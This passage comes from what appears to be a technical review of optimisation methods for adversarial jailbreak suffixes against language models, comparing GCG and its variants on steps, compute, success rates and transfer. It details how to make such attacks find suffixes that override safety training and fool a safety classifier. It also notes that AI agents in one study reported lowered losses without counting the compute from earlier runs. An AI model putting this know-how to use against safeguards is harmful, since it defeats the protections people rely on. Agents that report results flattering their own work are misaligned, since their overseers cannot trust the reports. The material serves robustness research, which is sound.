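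If 4 per cent of the positions have no effect, a search that avoids them saves 4 per cent of its trials. Avoiding useless positions therefore cannot explain the large difference between AutoPrompt and GCG, and it cannot easily explain Mask-GCG's reduction in running time, which averaged about 17 per cent. Most of that saving came from Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the time for 20-token suffixes fell from 1,097 to 779 seconds. On Llama-2-13B-Chat it fell by only 8 per cent. Changing some positions more often than others may have contributed to the saving, but Mu and colleagues did not test Mask-GCG's components separately.

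A position can also be important even when changing its token would bring little gain. Once the search has found an excellent token for a position, deleting it may ruin the suffix, even though no replacement would do better. Similarly, when a variable with high curvature in a smooth problem has reached its best value, the slope along it is zero, but moving it would raise the function sharply. So even if nearly every token in a suffix matters, the gains available at different positions can be very uneven.

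GCG already computes the losses needed to measure this unevenness. It tests about 26 swaps per position at each step, so researchers could record the largest decrease in loss at each position and compare the positions over a whole run. They could also count the swaps that lower the loss at each position, since the calculations above suggest that this count is as important as the size of the largest decrease.

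## Changing several tokens at once

When swaps at several positions would each lower the loss, GCG makes only the best one, even though it has already measured the losses for the others. A block update would make several swaps together. The fourth prediction was that block updates help when positions interact weakly, because each swap then still gives most of the improvement it would give alone.

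### Choosing a block in a smooth problem

Nutini, Laradji and Schmidt (2017) distinguish two kinds of block in *Let's Make Block Coordinate Descent Go Fast* (later retitled *Let's Make Block Coordinate Descent Converge Faster*). Fixed blocks divide the variables into groups before the search begins, and the greedy rule updates the block whose gradient has the largest norm. Variable blocks let the search pick any group of up to $\tau$ variables at each step, and the greedy rule picks the $\tau$ variables with the steepest slopes.

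Moving a whole block requires a limit on how fast its slopes change when its variables move together. Write $\nabla_b f$ for the slopes of the variables in block $b$. The limit $L_b$ satisfies

$$\|\nabla_b f(x + d) - \nabla_b f(x)\| \le L_b\,\|d\|$$

for every move $d$ that changes only those variables. Moving them against their slopes with step length $1/L_b$ then lowers the function by at least

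$$\frac{\|\nabla_b f(x)\|^2}{2L_b}$$

This is the one-step guarantee for a single coordinate, with the block's slopes and curvature limit in place of the coordinate's. For a convex function, if each of the $\tau$ variables has the same curvature limit $L$ on its own, then $L_b$ lies between $L$ and $\tau L$. When the variables don't interact, $L_b = L$ and the block's guarantee is the sum of the guarantees for the separate steps. If $L_b = \tau L$, the block's guarantee is the average of those guarantees.

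Two functions of three variables show both extremes. The search starts with every variable at 1.

| | $x^2 + y^2 + z^2$ | $(x + y + z)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 3 | 9 |
| Curvature limit of one variable | 2 | 2 |
| Curvature limit of the block | 2 | 6 |
| Value after the best move of one variable | 2 | 0 |
| Value after all three of those moves together | 0 | 36 |
| Value after a block step of length $1/L_b$ | 0 | 0 |

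In the second function, moving any one variable from 1 to −2 brings the sum to zero. If all three move that far, the sum falls from 3 to −6 and the function quadruples. The block's curvature limit prevents this by cutting each move to a third of its length, but the block step then reduces the function no more than moving a single variable could.

Nutini and colleagues warn that a block step can raise the function if each variable uses the step length that would be safe on its own. Dividing those lengths by $\tau$ guarantees a decrease for convex functions, but is usually too cautious. In their experiments, they also tried dividing each variable's slope by the sum of the absolute values of its own curvature and its interactions with all the others. If the interactions are weak, this sum is close to the variable's own curvature, so each variable can safely move almost as far as it would alone,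 even in a large block.

Their corrected greedy rule picks the block with the largest value of $\|\nabla_b f\|^2 / L_b$, so it may select a group of nearly independent variables over a tightly coupled group with steeper slopes. A more precise version uses a matrix of the interactions within the block, and for quadratic functions it finds the block with the largest possible decrease. But when the blocks aren't fixed in advance, finding that block is NP-hard even for quadratics, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist. Forward selection can approximate the best block by adding one variable at a time.

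### Drawing a random subset first

A hybrid rule draws $m$ of the $n$ variables at random and then picks the steepest one or the steepest few among them. It is the same as the random rule when $m = 1$ and the greedy rule when $m = n$.

| Variables drawn from 20 | Chance of including the steepest | Chance of including one of the four steepest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 72% |
| 10 | 50% | 96% |

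If four variables offer similar gains and the rest offer little, drawing five at random preserves about 72 per cent of the greedy rule's progress. This falls to a quarter if one variable accounts for all the available progress. In a smooth problem, random drawing saves computation because it needs only the slopes of the $m$ variables drawn at each step. A token attack gets all its slopes from one backward pass, so drawing fewer variables doesn't reduce that computation, but the attack can save forward passes by measuring only a random subset of the swaps.

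GCG picks the best swap from a random subset, its candidate batch. An attack can extend this to change several tokens at once, either by merging the best swaps after measuring them, as MC-GCG does, or by putting several random swaps into each candidate before measuring it, as MAGIC does.

### When two good swaps cancel

Let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the changes in loss from two swaps at different positions, each made alone. The change from making both is

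$$\Delta_{AB} = \Delta_A + \Delta_B + I_{AB}$$

where $I_{AB}$ is the interaction term. Suppose that the current loss is 3.0, that swap A alone lowers it to 2.5, and that swap B alone lowers it to 2.6. Without interaction, both together would give 2.1. If the measured loss with both is 3.0, the interaction term is +0.9 and the two gains cancel completely.

Two token swaps that might each help the search can conflict when made together. In the neighbouring tokens "hot York", replacing the first with "New" produces a familiar name, and replacing the second with "dog" produces a familiar food, but making both replacements gives "New dog", which has neither meaning. Interaction can also help. At the two-token local minimum described earlier, each swap alone raised the loss by 1, but making both lowered it by 2, so the interaction term was −4.

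In a smooth problem, halving two moves halves the gains that the slopes predict but reduces the interaction between the moves to about a quarter, so a short enough joint step is always safe. A token swap can't be shortened, so the only way to make a block of swaps safer is to choose different swaps or fewer of them.

The best number depends on how the gains compare with the interactions. If each of $k$ swaps gains $g$ alone and each pair loses $c$ through interaction, the total gain is

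$$kg - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,c$$

With $g = 0.2$ and $c = 0.05$, one swap gains 0.2, four or five gain 0.5, and nine gain nothing. If $g$ later falls to 0.05 while $c$ stays the same, two swaps gain the same as one swap, and three gain nothing. This is one reason to expect large blocks to work early in a run and small ones late. This reasoning assumes that the interactions don't shrink along with the gains.

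### MC-GCG merges the best single swaps

Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, keep GCG's candidate batch and add a second round of tests:

1. The attack measures the losses of its single-swap candidates, as GCG does.
2. It sorts them and keeps the $p$ best.
3. It builds $p$ merged suffixes. The first contains the best swap, the second contains the best two, and so on up to all $p$.
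4. It measures the merged suffixes and adopts the one with the lowest loss.

The attack can therefore change between one and $p$ tokens in a step. The first merged suffix is the one GCG would have adopted, so an MC-GCG step never ends with a higher loss than a GCG step from the same batch. This protects the attack from harmful interactions between token changes within a step, but the attack can still end up in a worse region after many steps.

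The merged suffixes cover only a few of the possible combinations. Seven swaps have 127 non-empty subsets, and MC-GCG tests seven of them. An early conflict affects every larger merge, as the example shows after adding a third swap, C, that gains 0.3 and interacts with neither A nor B:

| Swaps in the suffix | Loss | Tested by MC-GCG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | Already known |
| A | 2.5 | Yes |
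| A and B | 3.0 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 2.7 | Yes |
| A and C | 2.2 | No |

MC-GCG adopts A alone and misses the better pair. Adding the swaps one by one and keeping each only if it lowers the loss would find A and C with the same number of measurements. But each test would depend on the previous result, whereas a GPU can process all of MC-GCG's merged suffixes together.

Two of the $p$ best swaps may also propose different tokens for the same position. In the published formula, the lower-ranked swap overwrites the better one. In a 20-token suffix, if the positions of the seven best swaps were random, at least two would share a position 69 per cent of the time. Clashes are more common if good swaps are concentrated at a few positions. Keeping the best swap at each position would avoid the problem without extra computation.

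The second round takes little computation. Jia and colleagues used $p = 7$, which adds seven loss evaluations to a batch of 512, or 1.4 per cent. One of the seven repeats a suffix the attack has already measured. The paper on MAGIC criticises MC-GCG for these extra evaluations and reports 9.3 seconds per step for the complete method, compared with 8.9 for GCG. The complete method also uses a longer target text, which takes more time to evaluate, so merging may not account for the whole difference.

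### Several random changes in every candidate

In 2024, Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems, published Accelerated Coordinate Gradient (ACG), a method that starts by changing many tokens per step and changes fewer as the run continues. When swaps are random, there is a reason to use this schedule even if the swaps don't interact.

Suppose the effects of single swaps are normally distributed and add up across positions. A candidate with $k$ random swaps then has $k$ times the average effect of a single swap, but only $\sqrt{k}$ times the spread. More swaps therefore widen the range of outcomes, which helps a search that keeps the best of many candidates, but they also increase the average harm. The table gives the average gain from the best of 512 candidates, in standard deviations of a single swap's effect.

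| Effect of an average swap | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 4 swaps | 8 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in loss | 3.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| Raises the loss by 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Raises the loss by 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Raises the loss by 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −1.9 | −7.4 |

Early in a run, the suffix is still poor, so an average swap does little harm and swapping many tokens at once makes the most progress. Once the suffix is good, most swaps make it worse. A candidate with eight random swaps then almost always includes several bad ones, so a single swap works best.

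MAGIC also swaps several tokens in every candidate, but it has no such schedule. After its filter selects $j$ eligible positions, MAGIC builds each candidate by choosing about $\sqrt{j}$ of them at random and replacing the token at each with a random one from that position's shortlist. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* describes the square root as a compromise between running time and performance. With 16 eligible positions, each candidate changes four tokens. If each shortlist holds 256 tokens, there are about 7.8 trillion such candidates, and the attack tests 512 of them.

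The size of MAGIC's blocks depends on the number of eligible positions, so the blocks shrink late in a run only if that number falls. With four or more eligible positions, the attack never tests a single swap, so it may be unable to improve a suffix that needs only one correction. But it needs no second round of tests, because the measured loss of each candidate already includes the interactions between its swaps.

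| Attack | Loss evaluations per step | Tokens changed per step |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 512 | 1 |
| MC-GCG | 519 | 1 to 7 |
| MAGIC | 512 | About $\sqrt{j}$ |

Merging uses information about individual swaps, which gives it a large theoretical advantage if interactions are weak. Under the assumptions of the previous table, the seven best swaps out of 512 would together lower the loss by 17.7 when an average swap has no effect, almost six times as much as the best one alone. Even when an average swap raises the loss by 2, the seven best would together lower it by 3.7, while the best one alone would lower it by 1.0. If real interactions were weak, MC-GCG should therefore need several times fewer steps than GCG.

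### Separating the block step from other changes

The complete version of MC-GCG, which uses a reworded target and a starting suffix from an earlier success, averaged 55 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Most of the speedup came from the starting suffix, which by itself cut GCG's average from 510 steps to 64, not counting the computation needed to find that suffix.

When Jia and colleagues added only the block update to GCG, the average number of steps fell from 510 to 418. The number of loss evaluations fell by about 17 per cent, including the second round of tests. Success rose from 54 to 72 per cent, a difference of nine requests out of 50, or 1.9 standard errors.

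These gains are much smaller than those predicted for weak interactions, and much smaller than in the experiment that Jia and colleagues used to choose $p$, where the attack converged in about 400 steps and GCG in about 2,000. That experiment covered a single randomly chosen request, so it is weak evidence of the typical speed-up. The averages over 50 requests could understate the benefit if they count only successful runs, because MC-GCG's average would then include harder requests on which GCG failed. Clashes between swaps at the same position would also reduce the gain, so strong interaction is only one possible explanation for the shortfall.

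The MAGIC paper extends the comparison to all four combinations of target and starting suffix. The previous section gives the success rates, and the table gives the average number of steps.

| Target | Starting suffix | GCG | MC-GCG | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 510 | 418 | 334 |
| Reworded | Standard | 955 | 453 | 474 |
| Standard | From an earlier success | 64 | 46 | 40 |
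| Reworded | From an earlier success | 158 | 55 | 23 |

Both block methods took fewer steps than GCG in every row. In three rows they also succeeded more often, by 18 to 32 percentage points. In the other row, which used the reworded target with the standard starting suffix, they took about half as many steps as GCG but succeeded less often, by a little over two standard errors. Faster early progress may have led them to worse local minima, as best improvement sometimes did on the travelling salesman problem. GCG may also have solved more of the hard requests late in its runs, which would raise both its success rate and its average number of steps.

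The two papers do not provide independent evidence for MC-GCG. All five results that appear in both are identical, down to the average number of steps, so the MAGIC comparison probably reuses the earlier figures. That comparison also does not test MAGIC's multi-token step without the position filter.

MAGIC raised the success rate of MAC, an attack that averages gradients over several steps, from 56 to 70 per cent, although the average number of steps fell only from 503 to 489. MAGIC did not raise the success rate of Probe Sampling.

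*Claudini* uses random targets, which rules out any effect of rewording or special starting suffixes. At equal compute, the average loss was 3.88 for MC-GCG and 4.43 for GCG, but after tuning the gap nearly closed, with losses of 3.20 and 3.26. MAGIC did worse than GCG both before and after tuning. So merging tested swaps seems to help modestly, while changing several random tokens in every candidate has no clear advantage.

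### Whether blocks should shrink during a run

There are two theoretical reasons to start with large blocks and finish with small ones. Average swaps become more harmful as the suffix improves, and the gains may shrink faster than the interactions. The published experiments do not establish that this schedule works better. A direct test would compare shrinking, constant and growing blocks within the same attack at equal compute.

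ACG's design follows the schedule, but its average loss on the random targets was 6.43, well above GCG's. In a separate experiment against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, the AI agents in the *Claudini* study combined each method with LSGM's altered gradient. The ACG version reached a loss of 5.31 and the GCG version 4.56, though the comparison slightly favours GCG because the agents tried two settings for its version and only one for ACG's. Neither result shows whether shrinking the blocks caused the higher loss, because a poorly chosen starting size or rate of decrease could have the same effect.

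MC-GCG could provide better evidence, since it chooses the size of each block by measured loss. If large blocks help mainly at the beginning, it should adopt suffixes with many swaps in early steps and usually only one in late steps. We can't tell from the success rates and average step counts whether this happens. MC-GCG's advantage over GCG was largest, at 30 percentage points, when the attack used the standard target and started from a suffix that had worked for an earlier request. This could mean blocks remain useful once a suffix is fairly good. But the starting suffix may still have been far from a good one for the new request, so these runs may not resemble the late stage of an ordinary run.

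The most useful missing measurement is the interaction term itself, at several points during a run. GCG already computes the current loss and the loss after each single swap, so measuring the interaction of any pair takes only one more forward pass. Testing 100 pairs at each of ten points in a run would take 1,000 passes, about as many as two ordinary steps. MC-GCG already computes everything needed for one pair per step, because its second merged suffix contains the two best swaps. Whenever those swaps are at different positions, the interaction is

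$$I_{AB} = \mathcal{L}_{AB} - \mathcal{L}_A - \mathcal{L}_B + \mathcal{L}_0$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss before the step and the other terms are the losses with both swaps and with each alone. Logging this number would show whether interactions stay large while gains shrink. The two best swaps may not be typical, however, so researchers would also need to test randomly chosen pairs of improving swaps, including both neighbouring and distant positions.

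## Getting stuck, and the use of randomness and memory

Late in a run, few swaps still lower the loss, so a search can make no progress on most of its steps. The fifth prediction was that a search that always tests the same top-ranked swaps stalls at this stage, while one with moderate randomness keeps finding improvements.

### How a greedy search stops or loops

In a search without randomness, the next suffix depends only on the current one. If the search accepts only improvements, it stops as soon as none of the tested swaps helps, because another attempt would test the same swaps. If it always adopts the best tested swap, it must eventually return to a suffix it has already visited and then repeat the same path forever.

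Convex theory doesn't measure how good the stopping point is, because any point where all the slopes of a smooth convex function are zero is a global minimum. The theory only bounds the time needed to get there. A single-swap local minimum isn't guaranteed to be a global minimum, or even close to one. In the two-token example, the loss of aa was 2 above that of the best suffix. If aa and its two neighbours all had losses 1,000 higher, aa would still be a single-swap local minimum, but its loss would be 1,002 above the best.

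### Steps that raise the loss

GCG avoids the first kind of stall because, in the pseudocode of Zou and colleagues, it must adopt the best of its batch even when this raises the loss. It can keep its current suffix only if a token is on the shortlist for its own position, since a draw may then replace the token with itself and put the unchanged suffix in the batch. If all 20 tokens were on their own shortlists, about 87 per cent of batches would contain such a copy with the default settings. Programs that discard these copies therefore behave differently late in a run from programs that keep them.

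Without copies, the loss rises whenever no swap in the batch lowers it. The table shows how often this happens when the shortlists contain 5,120 swaps.

| Improving swaps on the shortlists | Loss rises, batch of 512 | Loss rises, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7% | 53% |
| 20 | 13% | 78% |
| 7 | 50% | 92% |
| 1 | 90% | 99% |

The loss therefore falls almost steadily at first and becomes erratic as improving swaps run out. Reducing the batch size makes the loss erratic sooner and so also adds randomness.

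After GCG steps up from a local minimum, the swap that undoes the step is likely to be one of the best available. With 20 positions, a batch of 512 includes any particular shortlisted swap only about 10 per cent of the time, so the search usually moves somewhere new. With five positions the figure is 33 per cent, and with two it is 63 per cent. This may explain why, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), the original algorithm was prone to loops on sequences of two to five tokens and the changes from *Faster-GCG* were especially important. That paper used GCG to find short replies that a reward model, a program that scores the quality of replies, rates very high or very low.

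In evolutionary algorithms, comma selection always discards the current solution, while plus selection lets it compete with its offspring. GCG uses comma selection. In *Empirical Analysis of the Dynamic Binary Value Problem with IOHprofiler* (2024), comma selection made it much harder to get close to the optimum on strings of bits whose importance changes during the run, but that problem has no local optima. *Hyper-Heuristics Can Profit From Global Variation Operators* (2024) cites a study that found comma selection better on a simple bit-string problem with randomly planted local optima. Which rule suits a token attack therefore depends on how often the search reaches local optima. Adding the current suffix to GCG's batch, and changing nothing else, would test which rule works better.

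### Keeping a record of tested suffixes

*Faster-GCG* breaks loops differently, by keeping a record of the suffixes it has tested. In the original version, removing this record hurt performance most. The 2026 revision repeated the ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 requests, 64 candidates per step and 500 steps. All variants below except GCG include the distance penalty.

| Choice of tokens from the shortlist | Record | Final loss | Attack success rate |
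|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws (GCG) | No | 0.350 | 58% |
| Uniform draws | Yes | 0.309 | 64% |
| Draws weighted strongly towards the top | Yes | 0.268 | 66% |
| Draws weighted strongly towards the top | No | 0.563 | 42% |
| Strict order of score | Yes | 0.292 | 64% |

Without the record, weighted draws did much worse than plain GCG. Concentrating the draws on a few top-ranked tokens makes the search more likely to retest the same swaps, including the one that undoes its last step. Uniform draws probably need the record much less, but *Faster-GCG* does not test uniform draws with the distance penalty but without the record.

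A little randomness gave the lowest loss, as predicted. A weaker weighting, not shown in the table, reached 0.289, close to strict order. The differences are small but probably not due to chance. Three repeated runs of a related version suggest that the average loss over 100 requests varies by about 0.006 from run to run.

Strict order with a record is deterministic, yet it reached a lower loss than uniform draws with a record. So a deterministic search need not get stuck if a record keeps it from returning to suffixes it has already tested. The fifth prediction should have treated memory as an alternative to randomness.

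### Averaging gradients over steps

Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, introduced Momentum Accelerated GCG, or MAC, which carries information from one step to the next. MAC fills its shortlists using a running average of the gradients,

$$\bar{g} \leftarrow \mu\,\bar{g} + (1-\mu)\,g$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the current suffix and $\mu$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. If $\mu$ is one half, the newest gradient has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and so on. With $\mu = 0$, the method is ordinary GCG.

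In smooth optimisation, an average of this kind is called momentum because it can carry the search over a small bump. MAC's average can't do that, because it affects only which swaps the attack tests, and the attack still chooses among them by their true loss. Averaging probably helps because errors specific to one suffix partly cancel out over several steps. Also, when the search returns to an earlier suffix, it no longer produces exactly the same shortlists. The drawback is that the average includes old gradients, which were computed for suffixes the search has left.

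The experiments used 100 requests from AdvBench, 20 steps and 256 candidates per step. A reply counted as a success if it contained no standard refusal phrase. The table compares average results over five runs for GCG and for MAC at the momentum setting that Zhang and Wei considered best.

| Task | Vicuna-7B, GCG | Vicuna-7B, MAC | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suffix per request | 75.0% | 76.0% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
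| One suffix for many requests, average over the run | 38.1% | 48.6% | 58.7% | 61.9% |
| One suffix for many requests, best of the run | 72.7% | 86.1% | 80.3% | 82.5% |

The largest gains, on Vicuna with many requests, are less than two standard errors because the five runs differed so much. The gains on Mistral in the first two rows are about three standard errors, before correcting for picking the best of four settings.

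The baseline may also favour MAC when there are many requests. Zhang and Wei's baseline updates the suffix after each request, using only that request's gradient. The original GCG method for many requests sums the gradients and losses of all requests introduced so far. Some of MAC's advantage may therefore come from restoring information from other requests that the baseline discards.

Twenty steps are too few to test whether a method avoids stalling. *Claudini* allowed several hundred steps in its random-target experiments, where MAC reached an average loss of 3.85, against 4.43 for GCG. After tuning, MAC's loss was 2.74 and GCG's was 3.26. MAC was ahead on four of the five models in both comparisons. Tuning mostly eliminated the gains from direction-first ranking and from merging swaps, but not MAC's, so these results are better evidence for averaging than the original experiments. They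 don't show whether the average helps by preventing stalls or by improving the shortlists throughout the run.

### Accepting worse suffixes with a falling probability

Simulated annealing, a standard method for combinatorial problems, proposes one random change at a time. It accepts every improvement, and accepts a change that raises the loss by $\Delta$ with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

The temperature $T$ starts high and falls during the run, so the search moves freely at first and becomes almost strictly greedy by the end.

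T-GCG, introduced in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, adapts this idea. It draws the shortlists at random, favouring tokens with better gradients, and then draws the next suffix from the candidate batch with probability

$$P(b) \propto e^{-(\ell_b - \ell_{\min})/T}$$

where $\ell_b$ is the loss of candidate $b$ and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss in the batch. The paper presents this as a remedy for GCG's fully deterministic choices, although GCG already draws its candidates at random and already accepts increases in loss.

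T-GCG's formula compares each candidate with the best of the batch, whereas simulated annealing compares it with the current suffix. Suppose the current loss is 1.00, the temperature is 0.01 and the batch contains three candidates with losses of 1.20, 1.21 and 1.40. GCG adopts the first. T-GCG adopts the first 73 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent of the time. Simulated annealing would almost certainly reject all three, since it accepts a rise of 0.20 about twice in a billion attempts. Even a very low temperature therefore does not make T-GCG less likely to leave a good suffix. At zero temperature its acceptance rule is the same as GCG's.

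The temperature also depends on the loss instead of following a fixed schedule. If the loss stops falling, the temperature stops falling too, and the search never settles on a solution.

The paper tested T-GCG on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 100 candidates per step and 200 steps, averaging ten runs. GPT-4o gave a second judgement of each reply.

| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
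|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| T-GCG, lower temperature | 73.6% | 37.8% |
| T-GCG, higher temperature | 66.9% | 31.8% |

At the lower temperature, T-GCG gained 4.9 points on the refusal test, about one standard deviation between runs and two standard errors of the difference. There was no gain when GPT-4o judged success. At the higher temperature, GPT-4o judged clearly fewer attacks successful, consistent with the prediction that too much randomness does harm. On *Claudini*'s random targets, T-GCG did far worse than GCG, with an average loss of 9.95. The temperatures may have been wrong for those targets, so this result doesn't rule out annealing in general. A different form of annealing did speed up GCG for Zhao and colleagues.

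Simulated annealing finds a global minimum with a probability that approaches 1 if the temperature falls slowly enough. If escaping the deepest local minimum that is not global requires climbing a height $d$, the temperature after $t$ proposals must still be at least about $d/\ln t$. For $d = 0.5$, a run of 256,000 evaluations can only cool to 0.04, where it still accepts one in three or four proposed rises of 0.05. The proof also requires every move to be reversible in some way. Gradient shortlists can break this condition, because a token may be on the shortlist for a swap in one direction but not for the swap back. The guarantee doesn't cover T-GCG, which uses neither the acceptance rule nor the cooling schedule.

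### Restarts and many short runs

An attacker can also abandon a stalled run and start another. If a 500-step run succeeds half the time, five independent 100-step runs take the same computation and do better if each has more than a 13 per cent chance of success. Real runs on the same target are not independent, because some targets are hard for every run. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments with random candidates, at least one of four attempts succeeded on 67 per cent of tasks, compared with the 80 per cent expected if all tasks had been equally hard.

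Whether restarts help depends on how the local minima are arranged. *Communities of Minima in Local Optima Networks of Combinatorial Spaces* (2012) studied the quadratic assignment problem, which involves placing facilities so that goods travel as little as possible between them. In instances resembling real ones, the local optima formed clusters, and the paper suggests running several searches in parallel. The clusters were much weaker in purely random instances. No published attack appears to have mapped the local minima of a language model's loss in this way.

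*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual 500 steps among many short runs. Its method, BOSS, optimises one suffix for 20 training requests. It runs GCG ten times for 30 steps each, selects four of the resulting suffixes and continues each for 50 steps. The ten runs start from the same suffix and differ only in their random draws, so a deterministic search would have produced ten identical results.

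BOSS also changes how the attacker selects suffixes. It scores each suffix by how many training requests have a low loss, the average loss, and the average loss over the hardest half of the requests. The table shows success on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model used for the optimisation, and average success on seven other models.

| Search | Score used to continue runs | Score used to pick the final suffix | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Other models |
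|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 500 steps | None | None | 43.7% | 52.5% |
| Short runs | New score | Average loss | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Short runs | Average loss | New score | 65.2% | 66.6% |
| Short runs (BOSS) | New score | New score | 78.7% | 69.7% |

The complete method gained 35 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but 24 of these came from the change in how it picked the final suffix. A version that used short runs and selected by average loss both times would isolate the effect of breadth, but the table doesn't include one. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues varied the number of initial runs while keeping the total at 500 steps. Ten runs often gave the best success on other models, and one run did worst. But a single run also leaves almost nothing to select from with the new score, so this comparison doesn't isolate breadth either.

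There are other reasons for caution. BOSS took 195 minutes and GCG took 471, although both made 500 updates with the same batch size, and dividing the steps differently cannot explain why BOSS was faster. The standard deviations in an additional table, which gives results for a second source model, are placeholders, according to its caption.

Iterated local search is a compromise between continuing a run and starting again. It searches until it reaches a local minimum, changes a few elements at random, searches again and keeps the result if it is better. Each random change leaves most of the solution intact, whereas a fresh start discards all of it. If these changes can produce any suffix, the method will eventually find the best one, but so will drawing suffixes at random, and with about $10^{90}$ suffixes that guarantee has no practical value.

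The AI agents in *Claudini* added iterated local search to MC-GCG in attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. This method reached an average loss of 0.23 on 40 requests that the agents had not used for development, while the best method from a separate series of experiments, which combined MAC with direction-first ranking, reached 0.37. The two methods differed in too many ways to attribute the lower loss to the random disturbances in iterated local search. On random targets, the agents added random disturbances to stalled runs of a method that optimises fractional tokens. After tuning, this version reached a loss of 0.37 on the development targets, while the best version without disturbances reached 0.12.

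The agents also searched over random seeds and started new runs from the best suffix of earlier ones. This lowered the loss they reported, but they did not count the computation used in the earlier runs. The gains did not carry over to new requests. A fair comparison has to count the computation from every run, including the failed ones.

### Low loss and transfer to other models

Escaping a local minimum lowers the loss on the model under attack, but it doesn't necessarily make the suffix work on other models. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix against four open models and tested it on others as the run progressed. Success on the other models rose during the first half of the run, when the loss fell steeply, but began to fall during the second half, when the loss flattened out. They interpret this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the search may have begun to exploit features of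 the four models that the others don't share.

This offers another explanation for the results of Xiao and colleagues. Every suffix in BOSS has gone through at most 80 updates, compared with 500 in the baseline, so some of the improvement on other models may come from stopping early. Stopping early could also explain some of the success on Llama-2-7B-Chat itself, because a long run can overfit to its 20 training requests as well as to its model, and the test included requests that the search had not used. Comparing BOSS with a single run stopped after 80 steps would help separate the effect of stopping early from that of the rest of the method.

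They also report results for a variant of GCG designed for better transfer. Using short runs and the new score only for the final choice lowered its success on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 64.3 to 62.8 per cent, but raised its average success on the other models from 59.1 to 68.7 per cent.

Lower loss and better transfer can also go together. For suffixes optimised on Qwen3.5-4B, *Faster-GCG* reduced the average loss from GCG's 0.312 to 0.251. Success on three commercial models rose from 4.1 to 5.6 per cent, from 0 to 0.6 per cent and from 16.0 to 21.5 per cent. MAC also transferred slightly better than GCG between Vicuna and Mistral. On Mistral, however, 46.0 per cent of requests succeeded with GCG's suffixes and 51.3 per cent with MAC's, but 42.5 per cent succeeded with no attack, so most of these successes did not depend on the optimiser.

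A developer testing its own model can ignore transfer and use whichever method reaches the lowest loss. Someone who can only optimise on a substitute model needs a different stopping rule, such as checking suffixes on a third model during the run and keeping the one that works best there.

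## Selection rules compared at equal compute

Most of the comparisons so far matched methods by number of steps, although one step can take a few forward passes or several hundred. The sixth prediction was that the ranking of selection rules depends on how much computation each step takes, so a rule that does better per step may do worse for the same total computation. Testing this requires giving every method the same amount of computation, but only one of the four other toolboxes that *AdversariaLLM* reviewed tracks how much an attack uses, and it records only the running time of a whole run. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) notes that researchers also often leave out details such as the tokeniser, the chat template and the numerical precision, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. *Claudini* avoids both problems by running 33 published methods in one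 framework with the same limit on arithmetic operations.

### The random-target benchmark

The benchmark uses the random-target task introduced earlier, in which a 15-token suffix alone has to make the model output ten random tokens. It removes the parts of each attack that deal with safety training, such as penalties on refusals, and tests only the search. It covers Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-2B.

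A low-loss suffix should exist for every target, because an instruction to repeat ten tokens can fit into 15 positions, but none of the methods found such an instruction. In a related experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B, an AI agent running GPT-5.5 developed a method that copies the target into the starting suffix. This method reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets, while GCG averaged 7.62 on the same model. The benchmark therefore measures how far a search gets from an uninformative start, and most searches stop far above the lowest possible loss.

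Every run may use $10^{17}$ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications inside the model. For a model with $N$ parameters, not counting the embedding table, and a text of $m$ tokens, the benchmark counts

$$2Nm \text{ for a forward pass}, \qquad 4Nm \text{ for a backward pass}$$

A forward pass through a model with 7 billion parameters on 25 tokens takes $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ operations, so the budget allows about 286,000 forward passes, slightly more than a default 500-step GCG run uses. The table converts the budget into steps, using each method's original settings and counting a backward pass as two forward passes. ADC, explained below, optimises fractional tokens and doesn't test swaps.

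| Method | Forward passes per step, or equivalent | Steps within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 515 | 555 |
| MC-GCG | 522 | 547 |
| Probe Sampling | about 80 | about 3,600 |
| ADC, one copy | 3 | about 95,000 |

For many of GCG's descendants, comparing at equal steps is almost the same as comparing at equal compute, because merging swaps, averaging gradients, rescaling gradients inside the model or ranking tokens by direction adds hardly any forward passes. So the sixth prediction matters mainly for methods that change the number of candidates or use none.

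Probe Sampling, one of these, did worse than GCG at equal steps and slightly better at equal compute in the comparisons described earlier. This fits the prediction, but the two experiments used different models and targets, and a gain of 0.33 is small for a method that can take about six times as many steps.

Running time also doesn't fall in proportion to the number of operations. By the formula, screening with a small model should cut the operations in a step by a factor of more than six, but Zhao and colleagues measured a speed-up of 3.5 times on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A GPU processes a large batch more efficiently than a small one, and some of the work in each step doesn't shrink with the batch. The difference is smaller for the revised Faster-GCG. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who designed it, report up to eight times fewer loss evaluations than GCG and a sevenfold reduction in running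 time.

### Average losses by selection rule

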